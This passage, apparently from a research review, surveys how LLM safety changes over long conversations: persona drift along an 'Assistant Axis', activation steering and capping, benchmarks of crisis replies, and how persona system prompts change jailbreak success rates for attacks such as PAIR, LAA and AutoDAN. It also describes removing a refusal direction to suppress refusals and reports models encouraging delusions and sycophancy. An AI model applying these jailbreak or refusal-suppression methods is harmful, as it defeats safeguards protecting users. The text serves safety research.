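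A chatbot's own earlier words can therefore affect how safe it is later, though the latest user message seems to matter more. If both comparisons used all 482 branched conversations, the reported test statistics imply that changing the user's message shifted the next reply by about 1.7 standard deviations, and changing the chatbot's reply shifted its following reply by about 0.4. Lu and colleagues similarly found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. Some of the effect of changing the chatbot's reply may come from the simulated user, who could respond more calmly to a safer reply. The judge also saw the rewritten reply when it scored the later ones, which may have influenced its ratings.

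### One user message against three

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, compared single-turn and multi-turn tasks across 25 recent models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist, with criteria such as naming a particular crisis line, and each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$. The score is the share of the total weight that the model's final reply earns,

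$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if at least two of three LLM judges find that the reply meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise. In 299 tasks the user writes one message. In the other 419 the user writes several, almost always three.

The models averaged 0.742 on the single-turn tasks and 0.685 on the multi-turn ones. Rein and colleagues do not attribute the difference to models getting worse as a conversation goes on. The two sets contain different conversations, so the multi-turn tasks may be harder, or their checklists may be stricter.

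The scoring rule is another possible cause. A model that gives a crisis line's number at turn 1 and doesn't repeat it at turn 3 gets no credit for it, although the user still has the number. When the researchers gave credit for a criterion met at any turn, the judges counted a further 13.5% of criteria as met, which might be enough to close the gap of about six points. Rein and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the reply a user receives is what matters. Their rule also agreed better with clinicians' labels, but the clinicians were told to grade only the final reply, so this doesn't settle which rule is better.

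The researchers also tried to measure changes from turn to turn. Three clinicians rated 492 replies for safety on a three-point scale and said whether each was fit to send. Their agreement was so low that Rein and colleagues withdrew the analysis. They measured it with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they applied the checklists to the final replies.

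Kappa can be near zero even if the clinicians agreed about most replies. Suppose two clinicians each call 95% of replies fit to send. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only about 0.05. Rein and colleagues describe this effect for another part of their test, where clinicians gave the same verdict on 86% of criteria about moralising but had a kappa of 0.21. Even so, the clinicians did not agree on which replies were bad, and without that agreement nobody can say at which turn a model's safety failed.

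The wording of the question probably matters, since "names a crisis line" leaves less room for interpretation than "is safe". Weilnhammer and colleagues found somewhat better agreement when 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual exchanges were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, and a clinician's ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.49. This is enough to detect a broad trend over many conversations, but not enough to identify reliably the exact turn at which a single conversation went wrong.

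Conversations with three user messages are also much shorter than the long interactions that OpenAI described. *DistressBench* has a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. This doesn't show that the model became less safe as the conversations went on, because if each of 40 replies had the same independent 5.6% chance of a violation, about 90% of conversations would still contain at least one.

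### What single-turn scores predict

Single-turn tests take fewer resources to run, so it would be useful if they identified the models that are safest in longer conversations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models both kinds of test in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*. The single-turn test has 715 items on risks to Chinese teenagers, such as meeting online contacts in person. The multi-turn test has 100 conversations, each with four fixed user messages. An LLM judge scored each single-turn reply and each whole conversation from −2 (clearly enables a risk) to +2 (safe and helpful).

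The multi-turn items require the model to use earlier messages. In one, a teenager admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly using the family's money, then in the next message wants to send more gifts to a livestreamer that evening. A test that contained only the last message would show what looks like an ordinary spending habit and leave out the main reason for concern.

The researchers ranked the models on each part and calculated Spearman's correlation between the ranks. Without ties, this is

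$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. The result was 0.732, where 1 would mean identical rankings. InternLM2.5-20B went from first place on the single-turn part to third on the multi-turn part, GLM-4-32B from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from third to eighth. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.732 implies that the squared differences add up to about 98. These three models contribute 54 of that, so the other ten moved less.

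A single-turn score is therefore a reasonable guide to which models will do well in general, but a poor way to choose between models with similar scores. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only thirteen models, and its 95% interval is very roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Some models would change rank even if the number of turns made no difference, because the multi-turn part has only 100 conversations and covers different situations.

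Single-turn scores are less informative about specific weaknesses. GLM-4-32B, which scored best in multi-turn tests, got negative scores in six of the ten conversations where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. InternLM2.5-20B got negative scores in only four of those conversations, but in six of the ten where a later message referred back to something risky. Failures of this second kind may be a comprehension problem, if the model doesn't work out what a word like "it" refers to, whereas giving in to an appeal to loyalty looks more like a weakened safeguard.

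As Wang and colleagues point out, the test also can't show how much a model's safety changes when turns are added, because the two parts contain different items. The judge may also have given somewhat too many negative scores. A human annotator checked 150 of its scores and disagreed with 40, finding 38 of them too harsh.

### Why ten turns are not ten observations

Each turn builds on the one before, so neighbouring scores tend to be similar. Many of Schessl's findings were no longer significant once he corrected for this dependence. Those that remained significant were also more likely to appear again in new data. In a separate set of 50 conversations, 25 of 44 findings that were significant after correction appeared again (57%), compared with 9 of 30 that were significant only before correction (30%).

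Dependence between turns reduces the effective sample size more for some measures than for others. Schessl's 11,639 pairs of turns were worth only about 435 independent observations for running totals, which carry every earlier score forward, but about 10,400 for the change in meaning from one message to the next. He also surveyed about 30 papers that report statistics on individual turns, and 26 of them did not correct for this dependence.

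The rise in concerning replies that Weilnhammer and colleagues found would probably remain significant after a correction for correlation between neighbouring scores. Their test statistic for the effect of turn number was $F = 518$, with about 7,300 degrees of freedom, which is much closer to the number of turns than to the number of conversations (810). If neighbouring scores correlated at 0.8 and the analysis had not already allowed for this, the effective number of turns would be about nine times smaller and $F$ would fall to roughly 58, still far more than chance would produce. The finding that the rise depended on the user's aim is less secure, because its $F$ would fall from 17 to about 1.9, which is not significant.

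Keeman and Keeman avoided the problem in their main comparison by using one average per conversation, but such averages hid GPT-4o's failure at turns 2 and 3. A researcher could instead compare each conversation's lowest score, or its longest run of unsafe replies, which would keep one observation per conversation without losing the worst moments. The conversations would need to be the same length, since the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three. Repeated runs also can't replace a variety of users. Keeman and Keeman's 70 conversations per model came from 14 scripts, so they are closer to 14 people each having the same conversation five times than to 70 different people.

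## Harmful answers after the persona has shifted

Drift away from the Assistant persona matters for safety only if the model then behaves worse. Lu and colleagues tested this by making harmful requests to models at different positions on the Assistant Axis, their scale from role-played characters to the default Assistant. They used role prompts to move the models to a wide range of positions in a single turn.

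### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, a prompt gave the model one of 275 roles and the user asked one of ten questions unrelated to the role. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as which strategies make a ransomware attack succeed. The researchers ran every combination of role, opening question and harmful question, for a total of 1.21 million conversations.

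For each first turn, they recorded the reply's position on the axis and the share of the 440 second replies that an LLM judge labelled harmful. The first reply came before the harmful question, so the harmful text can't have influenced its position.

The correlation between a first turn's distance from the Assistant and its harmful rate was 0.39 to 0.52. A first turn one standard deviation further from the Assistant therefore tends to have a harmful rate about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher. A linear fit on distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful rate (the correlation squared), so most of the variation between first turns has other causes. Chance is unlikely to explain the correlation. The ten first turns with the same role are not independent observations, but even with only one observation for each of the 275 roles, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95% interval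 of roughly 0.29 to 0.49.

A moderate correlation can come from a lopsided pattern. In an invented example, half of the first turns lie near the Assistant, and all of these lead to harmful answers 1% of the time. The other half lie far away. Two-thirds of these also lead to harmful answers 1% of the time, and the remaining third do so 41% of the time. The correlation between distance and harm is then 0.45, even though most distant turns have the same 1% rate as the near ones. The real results were somewhat similar, in that first turns near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while distant ones led to many in some roles and few in others.

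The roles "angel" and "demon", which lie about equally far from the Assistant, show why distance predicts so imperfectly. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, any activation splits into two parts:

$$h = \langle h, v\rangle\, v + h_{\perp} .$$

The first part is the position on the axis. The second, $h_\perp$, is everything at right angles to it, which presumably includes much of the difference between a kind character and a cruel one. An angel and a demon both sound unlike a helpful office assistant, so their positions on the axis are similar, but only the demon would gladly help with ransomware.

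Lu and colleagues think that leaving the Assistant persona makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits. The low rate of harmful answers near the Assistant may also have a simpler explanation. Roles that keep a model there, such as consultant and reviewer, don't encourage harmful answers, and the models rarely answer harmful questions without a jailbreak anyway. The role prompt also remains in the context at the second turn, so a prompt to play a demon could push the first reply away from the Assistant and separately lead to a harmful second reply, even if distance from the Assistant had no effect.

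### Steering towards the Assistant

To test whether the position has an effect, the researchers changed it directly by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations at a middle layer, at every token, without changing the prompt. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant, its economist persona, which had previously still called itself a language model, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The safety test used 1,100 pairs of a jailbreak and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Each jailbreak assigned the model a persona likely to comply. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. An LLM judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Its errors could account for a good part of the lowest rates, but not for a gap this large.

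Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models mostly gave harmless answers instead. For example, one prompt told Llama to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reporting violations to regulators with it. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only a little, perhaps because the jailbreaks had already shifted the persona and succeeded most of the time.

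Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated this independently on Qwen 3 32B. They rebuilt the axis from a sample of 30 roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They then combined one persona jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, 51.1% of replies clearly and usefully helped with the harmful request. This fell to 22.9% with strong steering towards the Assistant and rose to 57.7% with steering away from it.

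The exact direction seems to matter less than one might expect. Yoo and colleagues also built a separate axis in each language, and some differed considerably from the English one. Steering along a language's own axis had a slightly larger effect than steering along the English axis, about two percentage points where the difference was statistically significant. *Many Are My Names* similarly uses its axis as a measurement scale and doesn't claim it is the only possible Assistant direction.

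These experiments are good evidence that steering a model towards the Assistant persona makes it safer under a persona jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the shift in persona made it unsafe. The axis is the difference between default replies and role-played ones, so it probably contains some general harmlessness, and adding more of that could reduce harm whatever the cause. Testing the same steering against jailbreaks that assign no persona would help, because an equally large benefit there would suggest that the axis works as a general safety direction.

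### Activation capping

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, including those behind ordinary replies that need no correction, so it can make a model less capable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the trade-off between changing behaviour and losing capability for a similar method on four models and seven behaviours. Raj chose settings that lowered capability by at most one percentage point, then tried them on new data. Only 37.5% still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

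Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0) .$$

If the projection is at least $\tau$, the difference in the brackets is zero or positive, so the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. If the projection is below $\tau$, the minimum is the negative number $\langle h, v\rangle - \tau$. Subtracting it adds $(\tau - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v$ to the activation. Since $v$ has length one, $\langle v, v\rangle = 1$, and the new projection is

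$$\langle h, v\rangle + (\tau - \langle h, v\rangle)\langle v, v\rangle = \tau .$$

The rule thus raises the projection to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and leaves $h_\perp$ unchanged. The name "capping" is confusing because the threshold is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, calls this version a floor.

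The invented two-dimensional example from earlier shows the effect. Its axis was $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the default Assistant had a projection of 7.0. The table uses a threshold of 5.4.

| Reply (invented) | Activation | Projection | Activation after capping | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | (4, 5) | 6.2 | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| Turn 10 | (2, 3) | 3.4 | (3.6, 4.2) | 5.4 |
| A different character | (5, −1) | 3.4 | (6.6, 0.2) | 5.4 |

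For turn 10, the minimum is $3.4 - 5.4 = -2$, so the rule adds $2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2)$. It leaves the reply from turn 1 unchanged, whereas constant steering by 2 would have pushed that reply to 8.2, well past the default. Capping also leaves the last two replies five units apart. If one were an angel and the other a demon, capping would make both more like the Assistant without removing the difference between them.

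Capping a single layer did little, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once and tried many combinations. The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They didn't report capping results for Gemma. The best threshold for both models was the 25th percentile of projections in a set of 912,000 replies, almost all written with an assigned role or trait.

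Lu and colleagues seem to count percentiles down from the Assistant end of the scale, so about three-quarters of those replies fall below the 25th-percentile threshold, rather than a quarter. Two of their remarks make sense only if they count this way. They write that the default Assistant's average reply, which is near the top of the scale, lies at about the 25th percentile, and they describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th. Anyone who copies the method with percentiles counted in the usual way would get a much weaker cap.

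Setting the threshold at the Assistant's average also means that capping slightly alters a sizeable share of normal replies, perhaps half if they are spread evenly around the average. Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched, but it would be more accurate to describe the changes to normal replies as small rather than rare.

### How much capping helps and what it costs

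Capping reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, according to the paper, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. A 60% reduction would lower a success rate of 65.3% to about 26% and one of 88.5% to about 35%, still well above the 0.5% to 4.5% seen without a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks may still succeed because they also change $h_\perp$, which capping can't correct. In the conversation where Qwen played an information broker, the capped model still took on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

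To measure any loss of ability, the researchers used four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). Performance hardly changed with the chosen settings, and some other settings slightly improved the scores. However, the researchers picked the settings using the same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones. On benchmarks of this size, a loss of a point or two would also be hard to tell from noise. *Steering at the Source* (2026) warns that steering can make a model's text incoherent without much effect on its score on MMLU, the earlier version of MMLU Pro.

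None of the four benchmarks measures role-play, which capping seems most likely to damage. People use chat models to write villains, run fantasy games and imitate a particular author's voice. Even harmless requests like these move a model away from the Assistant, so a capped model might write tamer villains. The broker conversation suggests that a capped model can keep its role, but one conversation can't show how convincing the role remains. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) demonstration runs the default and capped versions of Llama side by side, so anyone can compare their role-play informally. A proper test would have people compare fiction from capped and uncapped models without knowing which was which.

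Lu and colleagues considered empathy when they chose EQ-Bench, because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". However, EQ-Bench tests how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue, and a model could do this well while replying coldly to a distressed user. Their case studies are more relevant here. The capped Qwen still gave emotional support to the user who was withdrawing from other people, but also encouraged outside contact. The capped Llama recognised suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. These replies don't seem cold, although the researchers don't claim they were the best possible.

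A more concrete problem is that a cap calibrated only on English would alter ordinary replies in other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default state in 31 languages with the English threshold, and only the English default was above it. The cap would alter replies most in languages with little text online. The researchers did not run the capped model, so it is unclear whether its replies would get worse.

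### From role prompts to ordinary conversations

The two-turn experiment and the jailbreak tests used prompts to assign the model a persona, so they don't show that a model becomes easier to misuse after drifting away from the Assistant persona in a long conversation about grief or consciousness.

One reason for doubt is that the role prompt stays in the context, so, unlike in a therapy conversation, the model still has an instruction to be a demon when the harmful question arrives. The two kinds of shift may also produce different characters, even at the same distance from the Assistant. A model that drifts towards being an intimate confidant may tell users what they want to hear, as the models in the case studies did, and still refuse to help with ransomware.

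The harmful request itself may also undo the drift. How close a reply is to the Assistant persona depends mostly on the latest message, and practical how-to questions bring models back towards it. Asking how to write ransomware is a how-to question, so asking it after twelve turns about loneliness might return the model to its usual persona.

The best evidence against these doubts is that capping also made the replies safer in the case studies where no prompt had assigned a persona. But in those cases the model had encouraged delusions, isolation and suicide, rather than complying with a request it would normally refuse.

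A direct test would be to make the same harmful request after natural conversations of different lengths and compare the answers with those given after matched control text. No published study appears to do this, but several come close.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that involved using software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding instead of a long conversation. The padding included random tokens, fiction and Wikipedia articles. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Length alone can therefore raise or lower refusal rates. Grok's performance on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000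 tokens, so its fewer refusals didn't mean more harm.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and its answer before a harmful request on the same topic. An internal signal associated with refusal appeared for 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the extra turn. This small drop followed only one added turn, and the figure measures the signal rather than whether the answers were harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were by turn 11. The simulated user was trying to get harmful replies throughout, so the result can't separate the effect of drift from the effect of the attack.

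*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for natural conversation. Its simulated users revealed personal matters at four levels of depth, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. The study compared replies to equally personal messages that followed different histories. The history affected the replies, particularly whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The total amount of deep disclosure mattered most, and its order mattered less. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of shallow talk. This is good evidence that personal conversations have a lasting effect on later replies, but the study scored sycophancy, companionship and humanlike behaviour, not answers to harmful requests.

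The method that Ding and colleagues used on programming sessions would suit the missing experiment. They put the same test question to a copy of the real session and to filler of equal length, then compare the scores. If the test question were a harmful request $q$, the effect of a natural conversation $c_t$ with $t$ turns would be

$$\Delta(t) = P(\text{harm} \mid c_t, q) - P(\text{harm} \mid f_t, q) ,$$

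where $f_t$ is the filler. A positive $\Delta$ that grew with $t$ would show that natural conversation weakens refusals. Repeating the test with capping would show whether the persona is responsible. Capping might reduce harm after the filler as well, so the telling result would be a larger reduction after the real conversation.

The experiment would need to be fairly large because harmful answers are rare without a jailbreak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 770 replies in each condition, each from a different conversation.

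## The same jailbreak against a model in different states

Because models rarely answer plain harmful requests, changes in their refusals are easier to detect with a fixed jailbreak that works some of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models this way, keeping the text of each attack the same and changing only the system prompt.

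Park and colleagues use "operational state" to mean the condition that prior context has put a model in just before a harmful request arrives. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR) for a model $m$ and an attack $a$. Park and colleagues add the state $s$ and write $\text{ASR}(m, a, s)$, so the usual figure is the rate when $s$ is the default, or "vanilla", state. A long conversation could also put a model in a new state, but they used system prompts because these are easy to reproduce. Each of the five prompts described a person high in one Big Five personality trait. The conscientious person, for example, was organised, disciplined and cautious. None of the prompts told the model to ignore its safety training.

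The researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and used three existing attack methods, PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN, to prepare attacks against each model in its vanilla state. They then sent the same attack text to the model in all six states, at temperature zero. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Its verdicts matched those of human experts for 92 of 100 sample replies.

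### Large changes in a few cases

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona raised the attack's success rate above the vanilla model's. The largest rise was from 2% to 58%, for Llama-2-7B with the conscientious persona under LAA. For Llama-3.1-8B under AutoDAN, the agreeable persona cut the rate from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, every harmful request failed in every state, so the personas alone did not produce harmful answers.

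The table gives success rates in percent for some of the pairs.

| Model | Attack | Vanilla | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-2-13B | LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
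| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Vicuna-7B | LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The count of 18 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the six states were interchangeable and no rates tied, the vanilla state would have the highest rate in one pair out of six, so at least one persona would beat it in about 17.5 of the 21 pairs. Although the researchers prepared the attacks against the vanilla state, which should have given that state the highest rates, half of the 18 rises were four points or less, which is at most two of the 50 requests. Even if every changed outcome went the same way, a sign test would need six of them, or 12 points, to reach 5% significance, and only four of the rises were that large. In three other pairs, all with Llama 3 or 3.1, a persona lowered the rate by at least 12 points.

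On all 520 requests in AdvBench, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 53.9%, similar to the rise from 2% to 58% on the 50 requests. But on two other sets of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, LAA had a 0% success rate against Llama-2-7B in every state. A program that looks for refusal phrases scored those two sets. It usually errs by counting too many successes, so the zeros are probably real. The persona's effect therefore depends on the requests as well as the model and the attack.

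The results also depend on the temperature. For Llama-2-7B in the vanilla state, LAA's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, the setting in the original LAA paper. At the higher temperature, the gaps between states narrowed under LAA but widened under AutoDAN.

Across the 520 requests, Llama-2-7B resisted the jailbreak in every state on 67% of requests for terrorist content and 60% of those involving danger to children, but only 12% of those for malicious software. The first two categories contain just 12 and 10 requests.

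Knowing the model's state would not have helped an attacker much. When the researchers prepared LAA separately for each persona, about 80% of the optimised attack strings for Llama-2-7B were identical to the originals. For the conscientious persona, the adapted attack succeeded 54% of the time and the original 56%, as measured by the program that looks for refusal phrases.

Park and colleagues also propose a State Sensitivity Indicator,

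$$\text{SSI}(m,a) = 1 - 2\,\text{Std}_{s}\big(\text{ASR}(m,a,s)\big),$$

which uses the standard deviation of the success rate over the six states. For Llama-2-7B under LAA, the rates are 0.02, 0.14, 0.58, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.44. Their mean is 0.24 and their standard deviation is 0.20, so the indicator is $1 - 2 \times 0.20 = 0.60$. A value of 1 would mean that the state made no difference.

An unsafe model can have a high indicator value. Vicuna-7B scores 0.977 under LAA because the attack nearly always works. The indicator also treats rises and falls alike. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar vanilla rates under LAA, 88% and 90%, but indicators of 0.881 and 0.621. The second indicator is lower because of personas that made Llama-3.1-8B safer. A developer would learn more from the highest rate in any state, reported next to the vanilla rate.

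### Role prompts that people share

Because few users describe their chatbot in terms of the Big Five, Park and colleagues repeated the LAA test with 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Backend Engineer". Without a role prompt, the attack's success rate was 14% against Llama-2-13B and 2% against Llama-2-7B. With Llama-2-13B, 11 of the prompts raised the rate, three lowered it and one left it unchanged. The rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. With Llama-2-7B, all 15 prompts raised the rate, to between 10% and 86%.

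The two models responded differently to the same roles. The data analyst prompt gave a rate of 74% with Llama-2-7B and 12% with Llama-2-13B, while the philosophy tutor prompt gave 24% and 64%. Across all 15 prompts, the correlation between the two models' rates is about −0.09. A role's risk for one model therefore barely predicts its risk for the other, even though both are Llama-2 models.

All 20 of the personas and roles made Llama-2-7B easier to attack with LAA, so the cause may be the presence of any such prompt rather than its content. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran experiments based on social psychology, also found that both of its personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. It suggests testing a persona without trait content, such as a bare name. A neutral system prompt of the same length would be another useful control for Park and colleagues'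 experiment. The large differences among the personas show that content matters too, but they don't show how much of the increased vulnerability it explains.

### The refusal direction

The same attack text can succeed when a model is in one state and fail when it is in another, so something inside the model must differ before it replies. The best-known candidate for this difference is the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

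Researchers can compute the direction as a difference between two averages. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, averaged a model's activations at the last token of 450 harmful prompts, did the same for 450 harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat r\rangle\,\hat r .$$

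The second formula removes the direction from an activation $h$ by subtracting the projection of $h$ onto it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, which measures the model's decision more directly than grouping prompts by harmfulness does.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. *Minionese* also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

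Park and colleagues found their own refusal-related axis by a different method. They took the activations of Llama-2-13B at the last input token, just before it replied to LAA, for 50 requests in each of six states. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of the 300 attacks would succeed, and used its weights as the axis. The AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976 depending on the layer, which means that a randomly chosen successful attack had a higher projection than a randomly chosen failed one about 97% of the time. The average projection in each state also had a correlation of 0.94 with that state's success rate.

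The second result adds little to the first. Suppose that successes have an average projection of $\mu_1$ and failures $\mu_0$, whatever the state. In a state with success rate $p$, the average projection is then

$$p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0 = \mu_0 + p\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Any measure that separates successes from failures in the same way in every state will produce a near-perfect correlation between states. The high AUROC may also be partly due to repetition, because each request appears six times. If some copies were in the training data and others in the test data, the regression could have learned which requests are easy to jailbreak.

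A transfer test gives better evidence. The researchers fitted the axis on the Big Five prompts and applied it to the role prompts. The AUROC was still 0.890, but the correlation between projection and success rate fell to 0.61. The axis therefore captures something the two kinds of prompt share, as well as features specific to one kind.

Park and colleagues do not claim that a shift along their axis causes attacks to succeed. To show this, they would have to change the projection directly and see whether the outcomes changed. In a related experiment on two small models, Zhong and Li built a direction for a "compliant" persona and added it to the activations at layer 20. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, down from 97.4%, but only 42.2% of its replies counted as real compliance. Most of the rest were incoherent or only partly harmful. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 69.0%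 to 31.9%.

Removing the persona direction from Llama at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts in the model's later layers, where it stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. The evidence for the exact location is weaker. Removing the direction at layer 20 restored refusals almost completely, but they had just added it at that layer, so the removal mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 failed, as expected, because that layer comes before the addition. The persona was also a compliant one, built partly from questions that asked for no warnings, so its effect on refusals is little evidence of how a persona such as conscientiousness would affect them.

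Zhong and Li also found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Moving a model towards the Assistant persona should therefore hardly change its position along the refusal direction. This fits the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that models steered towards the Assistant mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing.

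### Are some traits easier to jailbreak?

In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that a model's personality affects how easily it can be jailbroken. They used 16 versions of Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned to match one type in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which classifies people by four pairs of opposites such as extraversion and introversion. Under three attacks, the extraverted, intuitive and feeling versions were jailbroken more often. Zhang and colleagues explained this by analogy with people. Extraverts seek interaction, for example, and feeling types tend to be accommodating.

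All 16 versions came from one base model, but each was trained on its own data, which could affect refusals for reasons unrelated to the type. Park and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B agree with the claim about extraversion, since the extraverted persona raised the success rates of their three attacks by 4, 14 and 2 points. But the claim does not hold for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the same persona lowered LAA's success rate by 52 points on AdvBench, 28 on MaliciousInstruct and 30 on JailbreakBench.

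Conscientiousness shows even more clearly that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself, because its effect depends on both the model and the attack. Park and colleagues write that the conscientious persona changed Llama-2-7B's attack success rate by +4 points under PAIR, 0 under AutoDAN and +56 under LAA. (Their detailed results show a fall from 4% to 2% under PAIR, which makes the first figure −2.) Under LAA, the same persona left the success rate unchanged for one of the other six models and lowered it for the other five, by 2 to 12 points.

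Traits can still have a fairly steady effect within one combination of model and attack. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase each persona prompt and kept ten paraphrases per trait. With Llama-2-13B under LAA, the average success rate ranged from 18.4% for agreeableness to 46.8% for openness, and the five traits ranked in the same order as with the original prompts. The trait accounted for 73.5% of the variance in success rate across paraphrases.

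The prompt's wording also mattered. The original agreeable prompt lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, but seven of its ten paraphrases raised it above 14%. A study that uses only one prompt per trait could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

The evidence on low conscientiousness is more consistent. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, prompted five models, including GPT-4.1, to show high, medium or low levels of each Big Five trait. They report that models prompted to show low conscientiousness scored 20 to 40 points lower on safety benchmarks. These were mostly multiple-choice tests of topics such as ethics and truthfulness, and involved no jailbreaks. The low-conscientiousness prompt described someone "extremely careless", and scores on a general knowledge test also fell substantially. The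 models may therefore have been choosing wrong answers to act out carelessness.

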